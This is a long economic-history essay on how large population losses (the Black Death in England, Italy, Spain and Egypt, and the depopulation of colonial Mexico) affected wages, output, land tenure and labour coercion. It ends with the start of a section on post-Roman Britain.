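At first, crops rotted in the fields and building work stopped. The table shows roughly the first two years, using figures from Jedwab and colleagues.

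| | Real wages of unskilled workers | Output per head | Consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | −20% | −6% | +27% |
| Northern Italy | +87% (Florence) | −1.5% | +19% |
| Spain | −9% | −3.3% | Rose rapidly |

Prices rose because there were fewer goods to buy, while the survivors had inherited all the coins. Real wages therefore depended on whether money wages kept up with prices. In Florence the authorities let money wages rise for city workers but not for farm labourers, whose real wages fell. English law capped money wages from 1349, with some success in the 1350s.

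Historians disagree about when English workers began to gain. Claridge, Delabastita and Gibbs, in *In-kind Wages and Labour Relations in the Middle Ages*, studied permanent farm workers on lords' estates, who received part of their pay in kind. They found that these workers' cash and in-kind pay together barely changed for two decades after the plague, then rose steeply from the 1370s. The historian Mark Bailey places the decisive change earlier, between 1350 and 1375, according to Curtis's (2021) review, *Mark Bailey, After the Black Death*. But Bailey is mainly concerned with how markets in land, labour and credit worked, and these could have changed before pay did.

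Real wages kept rising until the middle of the fifteenth century, then fell as the population recovered. This also fits the village example, since new families would have to farm the poor land again.

### Why do day wages and yearly incomes disagree?

English day wages rose much more than output per head. The village example predicts part of this gap, because output per head includes landlords' income, and rents were falling.

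Another part comes from a fall in the number of days people worked. England had 20 to 27 non-Sunday holidays a year before 1348 and about 40 by the middle of the fifteenth century. The historian Ian Blanchard estimates that peasants went from working 264 days a year to between 200 and 210. If a labourer's real day wage doubled while his working year shrank from 264 days to 205, his real annual earnings would rise by 55 per cent.

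The peasants in Blanchard's account chose to take some of their gains as free time. John Hatcher, another historian, doubts that labourers had this choice. He thinks few farm labourers could find 250 days of work a year at the high rates in the wage records. If the labourer in the example found only 150 days, he would earn 14 per cent more than before the plague.

The wage records also leave out most people. They come from large building sites and large farms, whereas many peasants lived mainly off their own land. Peasants who sold grain could lose money when its price fell. Trade also suffered, in line with Smith's argument. Buying and selling became more costly and the wool trade declined, so some of the extra land per worker may have gone to waste.

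In northern Italy, wages and output per head rose by similar amounts in the fifty years after the plague. These figures seem to fit the simple prediction better than England's do, but they are a weaker test of it because economists estimated Italian output partly from incomes, so the two series were likely to agree. The English output figures rest on direct evidence of what people produced.

The fall in population can't easily explain a very large rise in average income either. Using Weil and Wilde's formula, Jedwab and colleagues calculate that income from land and other natural resources would have had to make up about three-quarters of all income for the plague to raise income per head by half. That share seems high even for the Middle Ages.

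### Meat, sheep and empty villages

Changes in diet are stronger evidence of rising living standards than wage records. Demand shifted from wheat towards meat, cheese and barley for brewing beer. People who are short of food rarely spend more on meat and beer, so ordinary households were probably better off, even if the wage records overstate the gain.

Many landowners also switched from grain to sheep, which needed fewer workers for the same area of land. Grain output fell, but by less than the population, so grain became cheaper. Borsch adds in *Thirty Years after Lopez, Miskimin, and Udovitch* (2004) that there was now more wool and more people could afford cloth. England began to export finished cloth instead of raw wool. Its total foreign trade shrank, but exports of finished goods per head rose.

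More than 1,300 English villages disappeared between 1350 and 1500. Most emptied over several generations as people left for better land or higher wages elsewhere, and the plague itself wiped out only a few. Jedwab and colleagues report that counties with fewer deaths had more deserted villages, because people moved to the places where deaths had been highest and wages had risen most. Forest grew back on some of the poorest soils.

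The number of landlords in England fell faster than the population. Between 1300 and 1500, the number of great lords fell from 200 to 60 and the number of knights and esquires from 3,000 to 1,300, while the population fell from about 5 million to 3 million. In the few parts of Europe with good records, the richest tenth owned 65 to 70 per cent of all wealth in the early fourteenth century and about 50 per cent by 1450.

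### Did the rest of Europe gain too?

The gains lasted only in some parts of Europe. In northern Italy, wages and output per head began to fall when the population recovered in the sixteenth century, and they kept falling until the nineteenth. In England they rose again from the seventeenth century, but more because of growing trade than because of the plague. If the population had stayed low, the gain from better land might have lasted much longer. A decline caused by low fertility would be closer to that case, since nothing would bring the population back quickly.

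Spain did not gain even at first. Real wages and output per head both fell steeply until about 1400, although fewer people had died there than in England or Italy. Wages later recovered, but output per head did not. The economic historians who compiled the Spanish figures think this happened because Spain was thinly settled before the plague. Most people already had enough land but lacked neighbours to trade with. In the village example, Spain's case is like going from nine families to four.

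Spain's experience is therefore a reason not to extrapolate from England. A tenfold fall in population would take any country past the point where everyone has good land. Beyond that point, little would offset the losses from smaller markets.

### Which cities recovered?

Cities offer a separate test of how much population size matters. If workers are much less productive in smaller cities, a city that lost half its people would become a worse place to earn a living and might keep shrinking. But if its prosperity depends on something the plague left intact, such as a harbour or good soil, each survivor would have more of it, and the city should attract newcomers.

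Jedwab and colleagues followed 165 cities, which held about 60 per cent of western Europe's urban population in 1300. By 1400, each additional 10 percentage points of mortality was associated with a population 8.7 per cent smaller. By 1500 the difference had vanished. On average, cities had regained their former size within two centuries.

Some cities recovered much faster. Venice lost 60 per cent of its people and replaced them in 25 years, and Barcelona lost 36 per cent and recovered in five. People moved in from the countryside and from places where fewer had died. Births could not have replaced the dead, because deaths usually outnumbered births in medieval cities. York admitted more than four times as many new freemen as usual in the year of the plague, and Orvieto offered immigrants citizenship and ten years without taxes.

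Other cities never recovered. Winchester had between 5,000 and 8,000 inhabitants before the plague and 3,000 in 1377, and it stayed small. Narbonne also shrank, while Hamburg and Liège outgrew their old rivals. The cities that recovered best had fertile land around them or lay on a coast, a river or an old trade route. Roman roads, by then about a thousand years old, also helped.

This is evidence against a strong downward spiral, at least for medieval cities that lost about 40 per cent of their people. But nine in ten Europeans lived outside cities then, so many could move in. Most people in today's shrinking countries already live in cities. If Osaka shrinks, few villagers are left to move there, and it can grow again only by drawing people from other cities. Even in the Middle Ages, migration only moved people from one place to another. A region with 10 per cent mortality had 13 to 15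 per cent fewer city-dwellers by 1400, a larger loss than plague deaths alone would explain.

### How Egyptians farmed the Nile

An English farmer needed rain, a plough team and perhaps a neighbour's help at harvest. Most of Egypt gets almost no rain, so its farmers depended on the yearly flood of the Nile. Borsch describes the system in his study of Egyptian irrigation.

Summer rain in Ethiopia made the Nile rise by about seven metres, with a peak in September. Canals led the floodwater into enormous basins, which were fields enclosed by earth dikes. The dikes held the water for 40 to 50 days while it soaked into the soil and dropped fertile mud. Farmers then let the rest run back into the river and sowed the winter crop in the wet ground.

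Each flood also damaged the system that controlled it. The mud that fertilised the fields built up in the canals, often by half a metre to a metre and a half a year, and people had to dig it out every spring. They also had to close the gaps they had cut in the dikes to let the water in and out. Villages maintained their own small canals and dikes, and the state was responsible for the large ones, which connected villages to each other and to the river. Some of the large dikes were more than 20 kilometres long.

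Fifteenth-century writers reported that the large works alone needed 120,000 labourers, 50,000 in Upper Egypt and 70,000 in the north. Nineteenth-century records suggest that this figure is plausible. Egypt still used the same methods then, and engineers counted between 91,000 and 165,000 men at work for 100 to 150 days a year. The amount of earth moved is also consistent with the figure. If each man moved 1 to 1.5 cubic metres a day, 120,000 men could move 18 to 27 million cubic metres in 150 days, and the engineers recorded between 21 and 29 million.

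### How the system failed

When there were too few labourers, canals silted up and dikes leaked. Water then failed to reach some basins and drained out of others before the soil was wet. In 1432, floods from broken dikes ruined the summer crops in some districts, while land elsewhere stayed dry. The basins lay in chains of up to eight, and one broken dike could threaten a whole chain. Borsch thinks the system could therefore seem stable for decades before a large section suddenly failed, and each failure made the next repair more expensive.

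The decay also made Egypt's best economic forecast unreliable. Officials in Cairo measured the Nile flood on a stone pillar to predict the harvest. A flood of 17 to 18 cubits (a cubit was about half a metre) was ideal. A lower one left fields dry, and one of 19 or 20 could drown them. In the early fifteenth century the scholar al-Qalqashandi wrote that the river often reached 19 or even 20 cubits and still did not water the land properly. The rule had worked for centuries because people had cleared the canals every spring. Once they stopped, the same flood height produced a different harvest, so Lucas's warning about past relationships applies here too.

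Borsch estimates total farm output as follows.

| Year | Farm output (1315 = 100) |
|---|---|
| 1315 | 100 |
| 1400 | 50 |
| 1410 | 45 |
| 1517 | 42 |
| 1528 | 36 |
| 1597 | 45 |

Whether Egyptians produced less per head depends on how far the population fell. By 1517, output per head had fallen by 30 per cent if the population was down 40 per cent, but by only 16 per cent if the population had halved. If the population had already halved by 1400, output per head may not have changed by then.

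The output figures are uncertain. Borsch extrapolated his figure for 1400 from treasury records, but revenue can fall for reasons other than a fall in output. By an older estimate, revenue from farming fell from about nine million gold dinars to little more than one million over a century and a half. Output fell much less by Borsch's estimate, so much of the money must have been collected but never reached the treasury, or peasants must have stopped paying.

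### Did Egyptian wages fall?

Borsch argues that grain prices in Egypt rose after the plague and that wages had dropped by the middle of the fifteenth century, the opposite of what happened in England. The best figures for checking this come from Pamuk and Shatzmiller, who collected wages and prices in Cairo and compared the wages with the cost of a year's very basic food, clothing, fuel and housing for a family of four. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their data.

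| Year | Monthly wage of an unskilled worker, in gold dinars | Wheat that a day's wage could buy | Basic baskets a wage could buy (1323 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1323 | 2.0 | 7.0 kg | 100 |
| 1385 | 2.7 | 8.9 kg | 119 |
| 1430 | 2.6 | 5.6 kg | 89 |
| 1480 | 2.6 | 6.6 kg | 99 |

A generation after the plague, labourers in Cairo could buy about a fifth more than before it, roughly in line with the simple prediction. By 1430 they could buy about a tenth less than before the plague, mainly because wheat had become expensive. By 1480 they were back to the pre-plague level. "Poorer" is therefore accurate for Cairo's workers around 1430, but over the whole period they made no lasting gain.

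Even this is uncertain. Pamuk and Shatzmiller found only about a dozen observations of unskilled wages for the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries together, and they mention Borsch's explanation only as a possibility. Their figures cover only townspeople, while Borsch writes mostly about peasants, whose incomes nobody recorded. Many peasants abandoned their land and moved to the towns, which suggests that life in the countryside had become worse. Their arrival would have held down wages in Cairo.

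### Was it the irrigation or the landlords?

The simplest explanation is that English farming, unlike Egyptian farming, could be done on a smaller scale. When half of an English village died, the rest gave up the worst fields and worked the others as before. Egyptian farms relied on dikes, which didn't work unless the whole dike was maintained. If the good farms in the village example had depended on a canal that took all twenty families to clear, the nine survivors would have had plenty of land but no water on it.

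In *The Black Death in Egypt and England*, Borsch argues that how well a country recovered depended mainly on its system of landholding, and that the difference was "not geography alone".

English landlords mostly lived on their estates or at least visited them, and could pass them on to their children. They tried to act together to keep rents up and wages down, but each landlord could gain by offering a tenant better terms, and they eventually failed.

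In Egypt the land supported the Mamluks, a ruling class of soldiers who had come to the country as enslaved boys. A Mamluk's holdings were scattered across the country, and many Mamluks had never seen theirs. The holdings often passed to someone else, and his children could not inherit them. Officials in Cairo managed the land and collected the income for the Mamluks, so landlords hardly competed with each other and could keep rents high. Landlords also had little reason to look after the land, because an officer might lose an estate in a few years, while a canal would be useful for thirty. Landholders were supposed to spend about a quarter of their revenue on maintaining the irrigation system, but the chronicler al-Maqrizi accused senior officers of keeping the money for themselves. The officers also forced peasants to work on the canals without pay, which gave the peasants another reason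 to leave.

A rough calculation suggests that Borsch is right about a loss of half the population. If four million people lived in the Egyptian countryside before the plague, about 1.1 million of them would have been men aged 15 to 50, who by his figures made up a little over a quarter of a village.

| Rural population | Men aged 15 to 50 | Share needed for the large canals and dikes |
|---|---|---|
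| 4 million | 1.1 million | 11% |
| 2 million | 550,000 | 22% |
| 400,000 | 110,000 | 109% |

After the population halved, the large irrigation works needed one man in five for several months a year instead of one in nine. This was a heavy burden on top of the work on village canals, but not an impossible one. The government could probably have kept most of the system going if it had spent the irrigation money on irrigation.

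Egypt's earlier history supports the same conclusion. A series of plagues that began in 541 and lasted about two centuries may have killed a third or more of the country's people. Egyptian farming already depended on the flood, yet in 720 an unskilled worker's daily wage bought more than 11 kilograms of wheat, about twice as much as in 1430. Pamuk and Shatzmiller attribute part of this high wage to lost exports, since Constantinople had also shrunk and needed less Egyptian grain. The population estimates are also little better than guesses. Still, Egypt could apparently lose a large part of its population without its workers becoming poor.

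England and Egypt also suffered somewhat different shocks. Curtis objects to assuming equal shocks even in comparisons within Europe, because later outbreaks were worse in some places than others. In Egypt the epidemics of 1430 and 1460 were nearly as bad as the first outbreak, and each took labourers from a system already short of them.

The last row of the table differs from the others because, after a tenfold fall in population, the large canals and dikes would have needed more men than the whole countryside had. No reform of landholding could have kept them all open. The survivors would have had to gather around the basins closest to the river and abandon the rest. Something like this did happen, since the villages with little or no harvest were at the far ends of the canals. A planned retreat would have worked better than letting dikes fail at random, but each canal kept open would still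 have needed a full crew. English farmers had no such minimum crew to fill, but today's farmers depend on one because they rely on fertiliser plants, ports and power lines that a few households cannot run.

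## When workers became scarce, did they gain freedom or lose it?

In the imaginary village, the nine families who survived the plague paid almost no rent because ten landlords were competing for them. The low rent depended on the families being free to leave, but landlords also gain more from a law that ties people to the land when workers are scarce. Serfdom faded in England after the Black Death, but it later became stricter in Poland and Russia. In colonial Mexico, the country that came closest to a tenfold fall in population, wages rose while a few owners took over much of the land.

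### What a landlord gains by force

Suppose a family needs 50 bushels of grain a year to live and works a good farm that yields 100. A landlord who can stop his tenants from leaving can take all of the other 50. The table compares this with the rent a free family would pay for the same farm.

| Situation | Rent from a free family | Taken from a bound family | Gain from force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty families, before the plague | 40 | 50 | 10 |
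| Nine families, after the plague | Close to 0 | 50 | Nearly 50 |
| So many families that the worst land in use yields only 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

In *The Causes of Slavery*, the economist Evsey Domar (1969) built a theory on this comparison, arguing that a country can have free land, free peasants and landowners who live off rent, but never all three at once. If land is plentiful and peasants may move, a tenant has to earn at least what he could get on a farm of his own, so nothing is left for the landlord. The northern United States had free land and free farmers in the nineteenth century, so most of its farms were family farms. A government that wants a class of landowners in such a country has to stop the peasants from moving. In a very crowded country it does not need to, because hungry tenants already pay as much as a serf would.

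Domar's main example was Russia. From the middle of the fifteenth century Moscow was often at war, and it paid its soldiers in land because it could not raise enough in taxes. The land was useless to them without peasants to work it. After Russia began to conquer the Volga valley in 1552, many peasants moved to the better soil there to escape taxes, raids and the persecutions of Ivan the Terrible. The greatest landowners could attract peasants with protection and good terms, so they wanted peasants to be free to move. The soldiers wanted peasants kept where they were, and the government needed its soldiers. Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later.

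Some peasants also wanted to stop their neighbours from leaving. A Russian village owed its taxes jointly, so when several families left, those who stayed had to pay the missing families' share until the next census. A shrinking country with large debts and pensions has a similar problem, since every young worker who emigrates leaves more for the others to pay.

Domar's theory explains when landowners want forced labour, but not whether they get it. He admitted he could not predict how a fall in population would affect peasants. They would be better off, he wrote, "provided they do not become less free". He also admitted his theory was of little help with England after the Black Death.

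### Why did England's labour laws fail?

Edward III's government responded to the plague within months. Under the Ordinance of Labourers of 1349, everyone under 60 who had no land or trade to live on had to accept work from whoever offered it, at the wages usual in 1346. Workers who left before their contract ended could go to prison. The Statute of Labourers of 1351 added a list of maximum wages, such as a penny a day for haymaking and threepence for a master carpenter. Royal justices fined thousands of people for taking more.

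These laws covered free workers as well as serfs. An English serf typically owed the lord unpaid work and needed permission to move away or to marry off a daughter. By Domar's reasoning, lords should have tightened these rules when tenants became scarce, and some tried. But serfs could now go elsewhere. According to Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018), the historian Michael Postan and the economists Douglass North and Robert Thomas argued that vacant farms and jobs in town workshops brought serfdom down. A lord who insisted on unpaid work lost his serfs to one who asked only for a money rent. In 1381 rebels demanded an end to serfdom, and Richard II promised it but later withdrew the promise. Serfdom declined anyway, and by 1500 few serfs were left.

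Domar suggested that English landlords failed to act together because the plague had hit them unequally. If one landlord lost 60 per cent of his tenants and his neighbour lost 20 per cent, the first would need newcomers and want peasants to be free to move, while the second would want them to stay put. Domar thought Richard II's later labour laws were rather half-hearted, perhaps because the great lords could look after themselves and most of the pressure came from smaller employers. Russia had the same division between great and small landowners, but its crown depended on the small ones for its army.

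He also considered whether the switch from grain to sheep had saved the English peasants. But he did not insist on the idea, because legal exports of wool, both raw and as cloth, fell by 27 per cent between 1350 and 1400. Nobody knows how much wool the English used at home, so the fall in exports does not rule the idea out.

### Why did eastern Europe go the other way?

In 1493 a Polish peasant could still leave the land after settling accounts with the landlord. Laws passed between the 1490s and 1532 restricted this right, and by the end of the sixteenth century Polish peasants were serfs. Historians call the change in eastern Europe the second serfdom. In Poland it began about 150 years after the Black Death, and in Russia about 200 years after, so the plague cannot have been the direct cause.

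Serfdom may have caused some later losses of workers. Migration to Ukraine left parts of central Poland short of workers in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, much as migration to the Volga did in Russia. Domar wanted to show that the Polish migrants left before serfdom became strict, but he could not establish the order of events. He thought it possible that peasants fled from serfdom while landlords tightened it to stop them.

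In *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* (1976), the historian Robert Brenner rejected such explanations. He pointed out that population had fallen in both eastern and western Europe, yet serfdom had collapsed in the west and grown in the east. He thought the outcome depended on the relative power of lords and peasants. Many western villages had long managed their own fields and won rights from their lords. In the east, lords had led much of the settlement, and villages were less used to acting together.

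Brenner's comparison shows that scarcity alone does not determine whether workers gain or lose freedom, but scarcity could still matter in every place compared. If it strengthens both the workers' position and the landlords' motive for using force, the result can differ from place to place.

### Outside options and the price of grain

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, put both effects into one model. An employer offers a worker a job and can also spend money on guards or on friendly judges. A worker who refuses the job gets

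value of refusing = outside option − punishment

A worker's outside option is what they could get elsewhere, for instance on a vacant farm or in a town. Workers will accept a worse job when they are threatened with greater punishment.

Threats are worth most to an employer who wants hard work. In the model, the employer cannot see how hard someone works, so he pays a bonus when the harvest succeeds, which happens more often if the worker tries harder. A threat allows him to offer a smaller bonus. Suppose it saves him 10 bushels each time he has to pay. If the harvest succeeds nine years in ten, he saves 9 bushels a year on average, but if it succeeds only every other year, he saves 5. How much effort he wants, and so how much force he uses, depends on

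gain from effort = price × output − outside option

When workers become scarce, less grain reaches the market and its price may rise, which makes coercion more profitable, as Domar thought. But workers' outside option (what they could get by leaving) also improves, which makes coercion less profitable. Coercion increases if the value of a worker's output rises by more than the value of the outside option.

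Suppose a worker can produce 100 bushels worth a penny each and could earn 60 pence elsewhere, a difference of 40 pence. Then many workers die. In a western district, the price per bushel stays the same, but towns and vacant farms raise what the worker could earn elsewhere to 90 pence, so the difference falls to 10. In an eastern district, foreign buyers push the price up to 1.3 pence, while what the worker could earn elsewhere rises only to 70 pence because there are few towns to run to. The difference grows to 60 pence, and landlords use more force.

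Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this is a plausible account of what happened in Europe. Western Europeans were buying eastern grain, and eastern cities were few and weak. The account would also help explain the delay, because the Baltic grain trade grew most in the sixteenth century. But they did not test this account against price and wage data.

Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, used the same framework to study 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. On balance, lords used more coercion where there was more land per worker, although the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. This supports Domar, but only for places that already had serfdom. Lords in all these villages could already legally demand forced labour, so the study does not show that a scarcity of workers would create serfdom among free people.

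The model gives two reasons to expect less coercion if population fell everywhere. First, there would be fewer customers as well as fewer workers, and foreign demand would not keep up the price of what the workers produce. Second, coercion has fixed costs. If employers have to pay for guards before they know whether they will find any workers, a tenfold fall in the number of workers has the same effect in the model as a tenfold rise in the cost of coercion. But employers usually rely on courts, police and laws, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that a full account would have to explain who controls these.

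### How many people did Mexico lose?

Estimates of Mexico's population loss after the Spanish conquest of 1519–21 range from 22 to 95 per cent. Most of the disagreement is about how many people lived there before the conquest. Newson (1993), in *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650*, lists these estimates for the whole of Mexico: 4.5 million by Ángel Rosenblat, about 17 million by William Denevan and 30 to 37.5 million by Henry Dobyns.

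Researchers with low estimates gave little weight to epidemics and thought the conquerors had exaggerated the numbers they saw. Those with high estimates relied on tribute records or worked backwards from the number of survivors, using death rates from better-known epidemics. Newson adds that views about colonial rule and about how advanced native societies were have influenced the figures on all sides.

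The later numbers are more reliable because the Spanish counted the people who owed them tribute, but these counts have to be converted into total population. A married man and his family counted as one tribute payer, an unmarried adult counted as half, and nobles were exempt. Researchers usually assume 2.8 people per tribute payer in the late sixteenth century, but the ratio probably rose later.

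In central Mexico, where most people lived, the population fell from a disputed 10 to 25 million before the conquest to about 1 million at its lowest point, according to Newson.

| People in central Mexico in 1519 | Share lost if 1 million remained | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 80% | 1 in 5 |
| 10 million | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 25 million | 96% | 1 in 25 |

A loss of only 22 per cent therefore requires both a low starting figure and far more survivors than this. Most researchers now reject the lowest estimates, and a tenfold fall is near the middle of the remaining range.

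The indigenous population fell for about a century. Smallpox arrived with the Spanish, followed in 1545–48 and 1576–80 by epidemics of a disease called *cocoliztli* in Nahuatl, the Aztec language. The 1576–80 epidemic roughly halved the population. Between 1532 and 1608, the population shrank by a ratio of 26 to 1 on the hot coasts and 13 to 1 in the highlands. It began to recover in the 1620s and 1630s.

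Individual towns shrank even more. *Pandemic Spikes and Broken Spears* (Diaz-Cayeros, Espinosa-Balbuena and Jha, 2022) follows 1,093 settlements that Spanish inspectors had recorded by 1548. Their average population fell from 2,377 to 128 by 1646, a loss of 95 per cent, partly because the authorities resettled survivors in fewer places. By 1790, 36 per cent of the settlements had disappeared, but 13 per cent were larger than at the start.

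### From tribute to wages

The Spanish first lived off the encomienda. The crown gave a colonist the right to collect goods and labour from certain villages, and in return he was supposed to defend the area and convert its people to Christianity. The system resembled the tribute the Aztecs had collected, and it depended on having many people to collect from.

In 1549 the crown prohibited colonists from taking tribute as labour. Officials instead began drafting workers for Spanish farms. *Forced Labor in Colonial Spanish America* (Abad and Maurer 2021) describes how this worked around Mexico City. In the 1560s each village sent about 2 per cent of its men every week, which provided 2,400 workers for 114 farms. A man's turn came roughly once a year.

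After the epidemic of 1576, officials had to raise the labour draft quotas fivefold, to 10 per cent, to get the same number of workers. A man's turn then came every ten weeks. Doubling the quotas would have been enough if the epidemic had only halved the population and everyone had obeyed, so many people were probably avoiding the draft. From 1601, officials sent drafted workers to a labour market where they could choose their employer. The number of drafted workers continued to fall, while rural wages rose substantially. Hardly anyone was still working under the draft for farm work when the government abolished it in 1632.

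Abad and Maurer conclude that scarcity gradually weakened forced labour. People could leave for mines, cities and new farms. The great silver mines of the north relied mainly on free workers, who kept a share of any ore they dug above a quota. In 1759 the owner of the Real del Monte mines got permission to draft up to a tenth of the men within 30 miles. The draftees were useful for digging tunnels, because an overseer only had to check that each had filled ten bags with rock. Working the mine itself required skill and care, and the skilled miners refused to work beside forced labourers, so the owner soon gave up the draft. A modern economy has many more jobs that require skill and care, and force is a poor way to get good work in them.

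The encomienda survived longest where plenty of people remained. In *From Conquest to Centralization*, Garfias and Sellars find that the crown replaced colonists with its own salaried officials sooner in districts that lost people faster. They suggest that colonists with few villagers left had little income to fight for, and that the crown no longer needed them to put down rebellions. The system lasted well into the eighteenth century in Yucatán, where the population stayed relatively dense.

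The comparison could have cause and effect reversed, because overwork and heavy tribute may have killed people. Garfias and Sellars therefore also used weather differences that had led to epidemics, and found the same pattern. This pattern is the opposite of what Domar's theory predicts, but it concerns who collected the tribute more than how free the villagers were, since they still owed tribute to the king's officials.

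### A century of depression?

The historian Woodrow Borah argued in *New Spain's century of depression* (1951) that population loss caused a long economic slump in New Spain, the colony that included Mexico. In his account, indigenous farmers could no longer feed the growing Spanish towns, so the colonists turned to labour drafts, large estates and workers bound by debt.

Later wage figures seem to contradict this. In *Climate and New World Virgin Soil Epidemics*, Skopyk (2022) cites research by Abad, Davies and van Zanden in which the buying power of wages rose sharply between 1580 and 1670, almost exactly the period of Borah's depression. According to other work he cites, output per head peaked around 1710, and workers in Mexico City earned more than workers in Madrid for much of the eighteenth century.

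Both accounts can be right if total output fell while output per head rose. The colonists also had good reason to feel poor. According to Abad and Maurer, the number of people legally classed as Spaniards in New Spain rose from about 18,000 in 1570 to 182,000 in 1650, while the average district lost more than 70 per cent of its tribute payers. If the total fell by 70 per cent, the number of tribute payers per Spaniard fell to about a thirtieth of its earlier level. No class could keep living mainly from tribute after that. Those who lived off other people's work suffered a depression, which could happen even while workers' pay was rising.

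The wage figures cover only people who worked for pay, while many indigenous families mainly farmed their own village land. The figures begin sixty years after the conquest, so they cannot show whether workers were better off than under the Aztecs. Wages also kept rising for decades after the population stopped falling, so something besides scarcity must have helped. The Spanish had brought oxen, ploughs and iron tools, which raise what one person can produce.

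Workers can be well paid without being free. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a worker under heavy coercion can earn as much as a free one, because the employer still pays for results. But the coerced worker is worse off, since he would have refused the job without the threat.

### Who took the empty land?

Colonists who could no longer live on tribute began to farm, which led to large private estates called haciendas. Epidemics had left land without owners, and the government granted it to Spaniards who asked for it. Officials also moved survivors into fewer villages, which emptied more land. Villages that had kept their people often contested colonists' claims in court, and these cases could be long and expensive. From 1570, a land-titling programme protected what colonists already held, so villages found it hard to get their fields back when their populations recovered.

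Taking land from the neighbours was also a way to get workers, which is why someone might want more land even when there was nobody to work it. In the imaginary village, a family could always leave a landlord and live on 60 bushels from the poor land. If the landlord takes over the poor land and keeps people off it, they have to accept whatever he offers, down to the 50 bushels they need to live, and he needs no guards to stop them leaving. Conning's *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism* therefore revises Domar's theory by making the result depend also on who owns the land at the start.

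Many estates also bound families with advances on their wages, a system known as debt peonage. These debts are ambiguous evidence of lost freedom, because employers can use advances to hold people, but scarce workers can also demand them before they agree to come. How firmly a debt held workers depended on whether the employer could get runaways brought back, which probably varied from place to place.

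Sellars and Alix-Garcia, in *Labor Scarcity, Land Tenure, and Historical Legacy*, tested whether population loss led to more haciendas. Simply comparing places that lost more people with places that lost fewer could mislead, because good soil might have attracted both Spanish landowners and dense villages, which suffered badly in epidemics. They needed a cause of death that was more severe in some places than others but had no other connection with land ownership.

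Rodents probably carried the disease behind Mexico's epidemic of 1576. In a drought, they crowded around the little food there was and infected one another. When heavy rain followed, they multiplied and spread into fields and houses. Tree rings show how dry each part of Mexico was in the early 1570s and how wet it was afterwards. Places where severe drought gave way to heavy rain lost more people between 1570 and 1650, largely through bad luck.

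Across about 1,030 municipalities, those where the population had fallen more steeply had a larger share of their rural people living on estates in 1900. Where the fall was steeper by one standard deviation (a typical difference between municipalities), the share was about 7 percentage points higher, compared with an average of about 26 per cent. These municipalities were also 14 percentage points more likely to have an unusually high number of estates for the area.

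This is the best evidence that depopulation led to large estates, but it is not conclusive. Before any adjustment, the share of people living on estates was almost the same in the municipalities that had lost the most people (25.5 per cent) as in the others (25.6 per cent). The effect appears only after adjusting for altitude, soil, distance from Mexico City and other differences. The estimates based on weather are also three to four times as large as those from an ordinary comparison. Sellars and Alix-Garcia attribute this gap to errors in the old population counts and to factors they could not measure, which is possible but hard to check.

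The estates in the data also date from 250 years after the population reached its lowest point. In the nineteenth century, new laws let estates take over more village land, and railways made that land more valuable. The link between population loss and estates was strongest near the railways. The epidemics may have given landowners only a modest advantage, which later governments helped them increase.

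### Was it depopulation or conquest?

In Mexico, conquest and depopulation each made the other worse. Newson and Skopyk both describe a debate between researchers who blame new diseases for most of the deaths and others who stress war, forced labour, hunger and resettlement. War, forced labour, hunger and resettlement also kept births down, so coercion was partly a cause of the scarcity of workers. Epidemics reduced births too, because they killed many adults of childbearing age, and widows and widowers in small villages had trouble finding new partners. Newson notes that a decline of only 1 per cent a year halves a population in 70 years.

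Comparisons within Mexico avoid some of this problem because Spain ruled all the places compared. In places that lost more people, royal officials took over sooner and large estates later became more common. These comparisons cannot show what would have happened if the same diseases had arrived without an army. England is closer to that case, but it lost about half its people, compared with nine-tenths in Mexico.

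The fate of individual towns suggests how much depended on what the conquerors could seize. Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues compared towns by what they had produced for the Aztecs. Seventy-four made cochineal, a red dye from a small insect that needs constant care. Europeans paid well for it, but they could not breed the insects elsewhere or run the work on plantations, so indigenous people kept control of production. In any year, these towns were only a fifth as likely to disappear as similar towns, and by 1790 they had 1.7 times as many people as those towns. Towns that had supplied gold, which the Spanish could take, lasted longer than similar towns but ended up no larger. Towns that had supplied quetzal feathers, which few Europeans wanted, did worse than average.

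Cochineal producers had another way to make a living, which colonists could not take away. A skill can protect workers if an employer needs it and cannot get it by force. Workers whose only alternative is a piece of land can lose it in court to someone with better legal help.

Employers with enough power can also replace the dead. On the Caribbean islands and the hot coasts of Mexico, where the indigenous population almost disappeared, the Spanish brought in enslaved Africans. This is the clearest support for Domar's argument, and it depended on taking people from another continent. In Mexico as a whole, the slave trade collapsed after 1640, when Portugal broke away from Spain and Portuguese merchants stopped supplying slaves. Mexican buyers did little to find new suppliers, although the price of a slave had already fallen from 13 years of a farm worker's wages to about five.

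Abad and Maurer give two reasons. The indigenous population was growing again, so free workers were easier to find, and slaves could escape to the cities or to free villages in the hills. If wages really did keep rising until 1670, free workers were not yet cheap, and the ease of escape may have mattered more.

England and Mexico both had vacant land after their epidemics. English lords competed to rent out their land, but in Mexico the government gave much of it to the people who wanted to hire the survivors. A country that shrinks because of low fertility will also have empty farms and houses. If a few owners or the state acquire most of them, workers may gain less from being scarce than English workers did.

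## What disappeared in post-Roman Britain, and was population the cause?

In the decades around 400, people in what is now England stopped using the potter's wheel, ran out of new coins and gave up building in mortared stone. Roman rule, which had begun in AD 43, ended at about the same time. The population probably fell too, though nobody knows by how much. Almost a thousand years later, the Black Death left England with about half as many potters, masons and smiths, but all three trades survived. If population loss destroyed the Roman-era crafts, a large decline today could do far more harm than we would expect from estimates of output per head.

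### What could an ordinary household buy?

In the early fourth century, a farming family in southern Britain could eat from wheel-thrown bowls made by professional potters, pay in small bronze coins, wear boots with iron nails in the soles and bury their dead in nailed coffins. None of these were luxuries. A handful of pottery districts, such as the one around Oxford, sold pots to towns, forts and farms across the lowlands.

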